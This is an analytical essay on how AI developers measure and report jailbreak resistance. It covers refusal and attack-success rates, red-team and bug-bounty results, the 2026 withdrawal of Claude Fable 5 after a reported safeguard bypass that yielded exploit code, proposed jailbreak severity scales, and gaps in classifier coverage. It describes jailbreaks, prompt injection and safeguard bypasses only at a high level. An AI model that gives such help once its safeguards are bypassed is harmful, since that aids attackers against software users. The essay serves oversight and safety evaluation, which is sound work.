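Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes who attacked the model and for how long. OpenAI gives a refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra under jailbreaks. xAI gives failure rates in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). All three companies have since released newer models. In the table, "not given" means the company doesn't state the detail alongside the figure.

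| Result | Denominator | Attacker | Budget | Judge | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: 94.67% harmless answers without a system prompt, 99.53% on claude.ai | Harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages | None | One message | Deliberately strict grading | Number of prompts, and results with classifiers on |
| Fable 5.1: no working exploit from Fable alone | Sandboxed hacking tasks | Trajectory Labs' red-teamers | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | Testers, then Anthropic | Number of tasks |
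| Fable 5.1: useful answers to 2 of 200 queries | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Gray Swan's automated attacker | Not given | Not given | Attempts per query |
| Fable 5.1: about as robust as Fable 5 | Hacking tasks, eight runs per model | A language model imitating a red-teamer | 400 calls | Automated check of the goal | How the attacker compares with an expert |
| GPT-6 Astra: 91.5% refused | OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | Not given | Not given | Not given | Number of requests, and whether attacks adapted |
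| Grok 4.1: up to 7% answered when asked plainly, up to 2% with a jailbreak | xAI's own set of prohibited requests | None, or an added jailbreak | One message | Another model | Number of requests and jailbreaks |
| Grok 4.20: 30% on AgentHarm, 33% on AgentDojo | Tasks from two agent benchmarks | Harmful users; planted instructions | Not given | Not given | Number of attempts |

These percentages can't rank the companies, because they come from different requests, different attackers and different parts of the safeguards.

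Anthropic's harmless-answer rates depend heavily on which safeguards are switched on. Both rates are for the same model without its classifiers. Adding the claude.ai system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, cut failures from 5.3% to 0.5%. A business that builds its own product on Claude doesn't get those instructions and would have to write similar ones itself.

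The 5.3% also includes some mild failures. Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5 mainly on illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm. Under the strict grading, many of these answers counted as failures even though they discouraged drug use.

Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests without the system prompt and 0.34% of them with it. Anthropic ran this test without the classifiers too, so these rates exclude any requests that the cybersecurity and biology classifiers wrongly block, including those in the safety margin.

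The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reports is up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of requests that the model didn't refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals, and its classifiers might stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing, but its new rounds of automated red-teaming are better evidence of progress than a fixed list of old attacks.

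OpenAI is also stricter about refusing requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with a fresh account may therefore succeed more often than an attacker whose account OpenAI already suspects. Both results could be accurate, so a reader needs to know which kind of account the tester used.

xAI's figures for Grok 4.1 have an odd feature. With its reasoning mode on, the model answered 7% of prohibited requests when xAI asked plainly and only 2% when xAI added a jailbreak. A real attacker would drop the jailbreak and ask plainly, so 7% is the more useful figure. The jailbreaks may have been so familiar that they warned the model of a harmful request.

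The newer Grok 4.20 had violation rates of 0% to 2% in chat but did much worse as an agent. It had a 30% failure rate on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and a 33% attack success rate on AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection. Grok 4.1's rates were at most 14% and 5%, respectively. If xAI ran the tests the same way, Grok became much easier to misuse as an agent between November 2025 and April 2026, a change that can't be seen in the chat results alone.

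Some of the numbers in these documents measure a model's dangerous capabilities rather than its safeguards. Google DeepMind publishes safety reports under its Frontier Safety Framework and summarises them in model cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks from capabilities in four areas: weapons, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes CyberGym, a test of how well a model reproduces known vulnerabilities, in its section on "Cyber capabilities and safeguards". A high CyberGym score means that the safeguards have more to contain, but it does not show whether they can do so.

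### Were there 11 breaks or none?

Trajectory Labs, one of the outside companies that tested Fable 5.1, reported 11 possible jailbreaks on four hacking tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that none was a jailbreak, because its policy allows the answers Fable 5.1 gave.

The testers still ended four of those sessions with a working exploit, each time with help from a less capable model. Anthropic's count is zero because it includes only forbidden answers, while counting the sessions in which the attacker reached the goal gives four. Anthropic's count is the right one for judging whether the classifiers enforce its rules, but the count of sessions is closer to what a potential victim would care about.

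Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 added little uplift, meaning help beyond what other tools already provide. Anthropic could test this by giving the same people the same tasks and the same amount of time with only a weaker model.

Gray Swan's result is easier to interpret because it has a clear denominator. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of the 100 dual-use queries and none of the 100 harmful ones. By the 3/*n* rule, with zero successes in 100 queries, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% for that attacker on similar queries.

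### What do 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak show?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to SC Media, a public bug bounty before the launch involved about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks for specific tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none.

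If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, this result gives a lower bound on the hours needed to find one. The 3/*n* rule then applies to hours as it did to FAR.AI's combinations, so the bound is a third of the hours spent. **With 95% confidence, people like these participants, working on tasks like these, would need more than about 330 hours on average.** For Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on Fable 5.1, the bound would be about 25 hours, although its professional testers may achieve more per hour than bounty hunters.

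The calculation wrongly treats all hours as interchangeable. Twenty people who each spend 50 hours are a much harder test than 200 people who each spend five, although the total is the same, because nobody gets far in five hours if it takes a week to find a successful attack. The four people who beat Anthropic's 2025 public challenge averaged about 50 hours each. A company that reports total hours should therefore also report how many people took part and how long the most persistent of them worked.

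People also spend far more time attacking a model after launch than during a bounty. If 10,000 people each spent one hour trying to break it, they would put in ten times the bounty's hours. The bounty result can't rule out a rate of one universal jailbreak every 330 hours, and at that rate they would find about 30.

It also can't rule out serious jailbreaks that work on only a few tasks. Finding two of these in 1,000 hours suggests an average of one every 500 hours, but with so few found, the true average could be anywhere from about 140 to 4,100 hours.

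SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, and that Anthropic denied the jailbreak was real. Later in June, Anthropic withdrew the model because of a jailbreak technique that, as Poireault reports, had prompted US export controls. The bounty's result could have been accurate and still a poor predictor of what happened in the three weeks that followed.

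### From "universal" to "critical severity"

Anthropic changed how it described Fable's resistance to attack over the next five months.

| Date | Claim | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026, Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours of a public bounty | A participant's technique that works across the tasks |
| September 2026, Fable 5.1 | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | A known technique that rates as critical on Anthropic's scale |
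| November 2026, Fable 5.2 | Safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's | A higher success rate for the same attackers |

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it argued that developers and governments needed a shared standard for how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft, Anthropic rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

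The rating combines scores on four scales. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, and breadth is how many different tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Anthropic may raise the resulting level if it thinks the scores understate the risk, but may not lower it.

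The claim about critical severity is weaker than the claim about universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to weaponise, on a model that offers high uplift. A universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work would score zero for discoverability and might not qualify. The new wording also doesn't include the number of hours spent looking for jailbreaks, so readers can't tell how thorough the search was.

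Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5 either. The technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal must therefore rank below critical on the company's scale, so "no critical jailbreak" does not mean "no serious jailbreak".

The scale provides an estimate of how much a jailbreak matters, which the word "universal" does not. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it before then would have greatly helped an attacker. The same jailbreak would now score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

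A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall even if the safeguard hasn't improved. If a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards, jailbreaking Fable would add little to what attackers could already do, and the rating would drop. The scale is sensible for deciding which reports are urgent, but it is a poor measure of whether safeguards are getting stronger.

The Fable 5.1 card still includes some of the older kind of evidence. It reports that Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours of testing. Anthropic concludes that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible", which fairly summarizes the tests.

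### Fable 5.2's blocks fell by 55%

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two kinds, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

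As with the August cut to Fable 5's biology blocks, the fall alone doesn't show whether more harmful requests get through. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and Fable 5.2 blocked 450 of the same requests. If those 450 included all 100 harmful ones, precision rose from 10% to 22% and no additional harmful requests got through. If they included only 80, precision still rose, to 18%, but 20 of the 100 harmful requests that Fable 5.1 had blocked got through.

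Anthropic states that the safeguards are as robust as before, but does not include the attack results for both versions that would settle the matter. The company had a suitable test for Fable 5.1, its automated attack test. When it changed the test's tasks and grader, it re-ran the test on four models, including Fable 5, to keep the results comparable.

When a request to Fable is blocked, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, which answers instead. A wrongful block therefore usually leaves the user with a worse answer rather than none, so counting it the same as a refusal by another company's model would overstate the inconvenience.

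### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic (2025) publishes enforcement counts on its Transparency Hub. The table shows the counts for each half of 2025 and three ratios calculated from them.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Reversals after appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 5.1% | 3.6% |
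| Reversals as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% |

Anthropic's bans more than doubled, but bans, like Meta's removals, can rise even when misuse doesn't, for example if the company enforces its rules more strictly. Calculating the share of accounts that broke the rules would require the total number of accounts and an estimate of how many violators Anthropic missed.

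Even then, the number of bans would not measure the prevalence of harmful conversations, because it counts accounts. Someone who opens 50 accounts and loses them all adds 50 to the total, while the customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations, whom Anthropic's monitoring later found, could add as few as one.

Anthropic reversed only about one ban in 850 in the second half of the year, but the share of bans that were wrongful could be higher, because a wrongful ban is reversed only if the user appeals and the reviewer agrees. The number of wrongful bans is therefore the number of reversals divided by the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and win.

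| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal and win | Wrongful bans | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,400 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 17,000 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 170,000 | 88.3% |

The published counts fit any of the three rows. Anthropic could find out which row is closest to the truth by having people review a random sample of bans, as Meta does for the content it removes.

The share of appeals that succeed, 3.3%, is also an unreliable measure of how many bans were wrong. It would equal the share of all bans that were wrong only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned and the reviewers made no mistakes.

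OpenAI's reports on malicious use describe groups it caught, which helps readers understand attackers but doesn't provide a comparable ratio. OpenAI and Anthropic both count the child sexual abuse material they report to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content and OpenAI reported about 75,000. This gap can't show which company's models people misuse more, because the companies differ in how many users they have, what users can upload or create, and how they look for the material.

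### The exchanges that no classifier checked

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the company's biological-weapon classifiers never checked 133 million contractor exchanges. Because the classifiers weren't running, they couldn't have deterred or stopped anyone, so the reassuring result of the later review depended on who the contractors were.

A safeguard's **coverage** is the share of traffic on which it runs. Prevalence and attack success rates usually don't reveal gaps in coverage. A random sample of all traffic would include some unchecked exchanges, but requests for help with biological weapons are so rare that the sample would probably contain none. Precision is calculated only from what the classifier flags, so it doesn't reflect traffic the classifier never receives. Red teams normally attack a product on which the classifier is working.

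If a classifier runs on a share *c* of traffic and has recall *r* there, and harmful requests are spread evenly, its recall over all traffic is:

overall recall = *c* × *r*

With coverage of 99% and recall of 95%, overall recall is 94%, one percentage point lower than with full coverage. In Anthropic's early tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and about 5% with them. At those rates, leaving 1% unchecked would raise the average success rate from 5% to about 5.8% for attackers who chose a route at random, but to 86% for attackers who knew where the gap was.

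Coverage is the easiest of these figures to measure, because a company can divide the number of exchanges that a classifier checked by the total number, without needing a sample, a judge or an attacker. Coverage is most useful when the company reports it separately for each product and type of customer, because a complete failure in a small product barely changes the overall share.

The word "coverage" can be misleading. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has a section on "safeguards coverage" that gives the share of harmful examples its cyber classifiers flag. The classifiers score at or near the maximum, but that figure is recall on a test set, so it would have been just as high if the classifiers had been off for half of Anthropic's customers.

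Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic gives vetted organisations direct access to Mythos and also uses it in Claude Security, a code-scanning product available to all Claude Enterprise customers. Attack results for Fable don't apply to either form of access, so protection depends on the vetting and on the limits of the product.

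### What EU law asks for

The European Union regulates content moderation and AI models separately, and its rules for each resemble one of the two traditions.

The Digital Services Act covers online services that carry or store users' content, including social media platforms. Services that moderate content must report on it at least once a year, unless they are run by small companies. Article 15 requires reports on automated moderation to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Online platforms must also report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. The largest platforms report twice a year and break down accuracy by official EU language, which could show that a classifier works well in English but badly in Maltese.

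The phrase "rate of error" doesn't specify a denominator. In the opening example of 1,000 conversations, the classifier mislabelled 1.4% of all conversations, 60% of what it flagged was acceptable, and it missed 20% of the violations. A company could call any of these its error rate, and most would prefer to publish the first. None of these figures would account for traffic the classifier never ran on.

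The act's categories also fit chatbots awkwardly, because a chatbot writes its answers instead of hosting what other people wrote. An AI company can't assume it is exempt, especially if its product includes a search engine, but the reporting duties make the most sense for platforms.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. Companies can sign the EU's 2025 code of practice to help show that they comply. Under the code, safeguards should be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the code and a similar law in California.

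The code doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours for an attack. Leaving these out is defensible, because a company could easily meet a fixed number by testing with a weak attacker. But it means two companies can both call their safeguards sufficiently robust after very different tests. Companies send the detailed results to the EU's AI Office, but under the code, they need to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Regulators may therefore be able to compare attackers, budgets and judges across companies even when the public can't.

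## Should one successful jailbreak count as a failure?

EU law does not specify how much resistance to attack is enough. In June 2026 the US government had to decide this for Claude Fable 5, after it learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Its decision took the model offline for 19 days.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It also released Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyberdefence. Within days the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's description of the report, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

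Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, which required the company to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

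The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. The government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

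Anthropic, Amazon and the government then reviewed the evidence together. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

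### Why did the government act?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the administration's account the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration imposed the controls "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

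A senior official similarly complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough, given the expectations set before the launch. A source close to Anthropic disputed parts of the official's account and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Officials had good reason to worry about what a bypass might expose. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards keep Fable's users from the same abilities, and officials could not tell from a report with a few examples how much of those abilities a bypass would release. Stopping access during an investigation is easier to justify than a permanent ban, because a mistaken pause interrupts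 service for weeks, while an attacker with those abilities might do irreversible damage.

The government's case was harder to assess because its letter gave no details of the danger. Fortune reports that officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, even after Anthropic argued that other models could do the same. Two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the severity of the bypass as contested.

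### Was the bypass as minor as Anthropic said?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day of the order, describes the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. Testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red-teaming before launch. Anthropic added that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass.

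Anthropic later tested this and found that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request. She told *The Atlantic* that it described "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined the safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement would be significant because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order,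 but the account of it comes from Anthropic.

These findings are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. Suppose the report contained five vulnerabilities and weaker models could find all five. Even if those five were a random sample of what the technique could uncover, up to 45% of the rest could still be beyond weaker models, because models able to find only 55% of the vulnerabilities would have about a 5% chance of finding all five (0.55⁵). A model may also find a flaw more easily when it is shown a piece of code that contains a known one than when it has to search a large program that may contain none.

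In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a more direct test. Researchers would choose real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit the software, some using Fable with the reported technique and others using the two weaker models. If the Fable group did better, the bypass would have provided uplift. This test would have addressed the government's fear much better than repeating the report's examples.

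There was also evidence of weakness beyond the Amazon report. CNAS notes that Fable 5's model card describes a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute, which developed it within hours for single-message conversations and extended it within days to multi-step agentic tasks. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which implies that this one worked on a limited range of tasks. Still, a technique that keeps working throughout a long agentic task may be more useful to an attacker than one that finds a few known flaws.

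### The repair

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases, the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often.

According to Anthropic, the technique had reached only into the safety margin, so the fix made the model less useful to programmers in order to block answers that Anthropic considered harmless. Users may still have been able to get those answers, because Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities.

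The repair would still be worthwhile if the technique could have led to help that only Fable could give. This is another reason to measure the technique's reach before deciding how many wrongful blocks to accept for a repair.

### Would this standard halt every release?

Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the whole industry did it. This is right if any bypass counts as a failure, since the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also describes a mathematical proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof rules out a standard of zero jailbreaks, but it doesn't show how much time or money finding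 one would take, so a standard could still require that jailbreaks be very slow or expensive to find.

Sacks's account implies a different rule, under which a company may release an imperfect model but must fix a reported bypass or withdraw the model until it does. Companies could follow that rule. In earlier experiments, Anthropic built a repaired classifier in less than an hour, although testing and deploying it took longer. Nobody could reliably build, test and deploy a repair in the 90 minutes that Anthropic's source described.

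Even the repair-or-withdraw rule needs a severity threshold. Suppose researchers report one minor bypass a month and each repair takes four days. If the company withdrew the model during each repair, the model would be offline about 13% of the time. The company could reduce reports by blocking far more harmless requests or by making bypasses harder to report. With a threshold, it could keep the model running while it repaired minor flaws and withdraw it only for dangerous ones.

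### One bypass under four definitions of failure

One genuine success disproves a claim that nobody can get past a safeguard, but Anthropic had not made that claim. It said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks. Whether Amazon's bypass counts as a failure depends on the definition of failure.

| Definition of failure | Did Amazon's bypass qualify? |
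|---|---|
| Fable answers a request that its classifiers should have blocked | Yes |
| Fable helps with a high-risk use | Arguably, because of the exploit code |
| Fable gives help that weaker models cannot | Not in Anthropic's tests |
| One technique works across a wide range of harmful tasks | No public evidence that it did |

The second row is less favourable to Anthropic than its public statements suggest. The company called the bypass a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. But its list of high-risk uses, published after Fable returned, includes developing exploits, and in one case the model had written code that demonstrated an exploit. Demonstrating a known flaw is much less dangerous than building a new weapon, so Anthropic's two positions may be compatible, but the definition has to specify how to distinguish demonstrating a flaw from building a weapon.

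Before one success can show whether a safeguard failed, a test must therefore state what harmful output the attacker has to obtain (such as a working exploit for an unrepaired flaw), how many tasks the technique has to work on, and what the attacker could do without the model. With these criteria fixed in advance, one success can be a serious failure even if nobody repeats it. For example, a complete and accurate plan for a biological weapon would qualify even if the technique worked on no other task.

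Anthropic now separates universal jailbreaks from two lesser kinds. A minor jailbreak gets answers only from the safety margin, and a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. When the company rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable shortly after launch, it told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. The definition is reasonable, but the company can reject almost any claim unless it also states a baseline for "meaningful".

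### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic drafted its severity scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, to make such judgements consistent. The table shows what earns a low or a high score on each of its four parts, as Anthropic describes them:

| Scale | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, give the same help | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
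| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public or very easy to find |

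Capability gain measures how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. If a jailbroken model produces ten possible exploits and only one works, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker needs expertise to recognise the one that works.

An assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level, from 0 to 4. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns level 0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's examples range from a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, at level 4, to a textbook example of a database attack, at level 0.

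Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's calculated severity level if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, a fix is unlikely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using against power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

#### Does adding the scores make sense?

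Adding may seem odd, because harm depends on several factors multiplied together, such as the damage from each use and the number of people who can use the technique. But if each score is a logarithm, adding scores is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*

Suppose each extra point on any scale means a threefold increase. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for discoverability then has the same total as one that scores 2 on both, if their other scores match. The first does nine times as much damage per use, but only a ninth as many people can obtain it, so the expected harm is equal. The rule about zero is also consistent with expected harm, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities does no extra harm however many people have it.

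But the sum depends on the assumption that a point means the same on every scale, which no data yet support. If a point of capability gain meant a tenfold increase and a point of discoverability a twofold one, the first jailbreak in the example would be 25 times as harmful as the second, even though their totals are equal.

#### Log4Shell, scored three times

The table below extends Anthropic's Log4Shell example with invented scores. The jailbreak makes a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability and nothing else. It usually works within a few tries, and only a trusted reporter knows about it.

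| | Before anyone else finds the flaw | When a few specialist tools can find it | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 | not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 | not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 0 | not scored |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The model's answer is the same in all three columns. The first column shows why Anthropic allows itself to raise a level. Log4Shell's breadth score of zero would badly understate the danger, because the flaw affected software used worldwide and an attacker who learned of it first could have done enormous damage with it alone.

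Amazon's bypass would score zero for capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right, and the assessment would end at level 0. If the government was right that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, the score would be higher and the other three scales would matter. Scoring the bypass this way would not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have shown both sides that they disagreed about capability gain and that an uplift test could resolve the disagreement.

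Capability gain may also give too little weight to novices. The top score requires expert-level output or a large benefit to experts, yet Anthropic's own report of September 2026 found that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks. A jailbreak that brought 10,000 beginners up to the level of an average professional might do more damage than one that made ten experts faster. Discoverability and ease of weaponisation would capture part of this difference, but only if capability gain were above zero.

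### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November 2026. Ferreira compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. In June, CNAS had suggested a different set of four for the US government to use.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, as Ferreira describes it | CNAS |
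|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Scope | Universality |
| How much effort does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | – |
| Who can obtain it? | Discoverability | – | Diffusion |
| Does it survive long conversations and agentic work? | – | – | Depth |

The Forum's three criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four. Ease of deployment might also cover part of discoverability, since a technique that anyone can copy from a website is easy to deploy. Scoring the two separately is still useful, because a combined score could obscure future risk. A secret technique that works on the first try isn't dangerous to the public today, but it will be if it leaks.

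Depth would be a useful addition to either industry scale, because two jailbreaks with the same breadth could differ greatly in how long they keep a model complying. A jailbreak that gets one answer can help someone who needs a single fact, but an attacker who wants a model to break into a network needs it to keep complying through many steps.

None of the three sets includes where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious on an agent that controls a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. It also argues that CVSS had a similar weakness, because the score describes a flaw in isolation and doesn't reflect whether attackers are using it. The article cites research finding that choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced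 CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that takes more of the circumstances into account.

Software security teams also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that using it can take an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy and reduce risk as much. An equivalent for jailbreaks would need data on which techniques people use, and companies could get some of that from the monitoring they already do.

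### Can developers grade their own failures?

A company that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, which some do, and would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale. It favours a scoring project at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The article's author helped found that project, and its founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so using the project would reduce the companies' control without removing their influence.

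Gleave and co-authors' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes companies that listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee any action. According to the paper, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies, so a less established researcher would probably have more difficulty.

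Anthropic may never lower a calculated level, but this rule offers less protection than it appears to because Anthropic also chooses the scores used in the calculation. A zero for capability gain ends the assessment regardless of breadth or discoverability, and the choice of comparison models can decide that score. Anthropic may well have judged correctly in June, and may also have done so when it reclassified all 11 of Trajectory Labs' reported jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, but in both cases it was ruling on its own product.

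CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies, assess its severity and choose a response, ranging from a repair to cutting off public access. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, and only a government is likely to have access to every company's models and to classified information about attackers. But officials can also misjudge a jailbreak or be slow to explain themselves, and in June they acted before any such process existed.

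Publishing the reasons would make either arrangement more trustworthy. An assessor could release the four scores, the comparison models and the number of attempts while keeping the technique secret. Two independent teams could also score the same report without seeing each other's results. If their scores often differed by more than one level, the scale would be too vague to justify withdrawing a model.

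### Can the baseline drift upward?

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. It therefore makes sense to compare a jailbroken model with its rivals when deciding what to repair first. But if every company judges its models against those already available, the total help available to attackers can grow without any company failing a test.

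Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, gives attackers 10% more help than the best existing tool, and companies treat any gain below 20% as minor. Every release passes, but after ten releases attackers have 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the help they started with. If companies had compared each release with the tools available at the start, the second would have exceeded the limit, with a gain of 21%.

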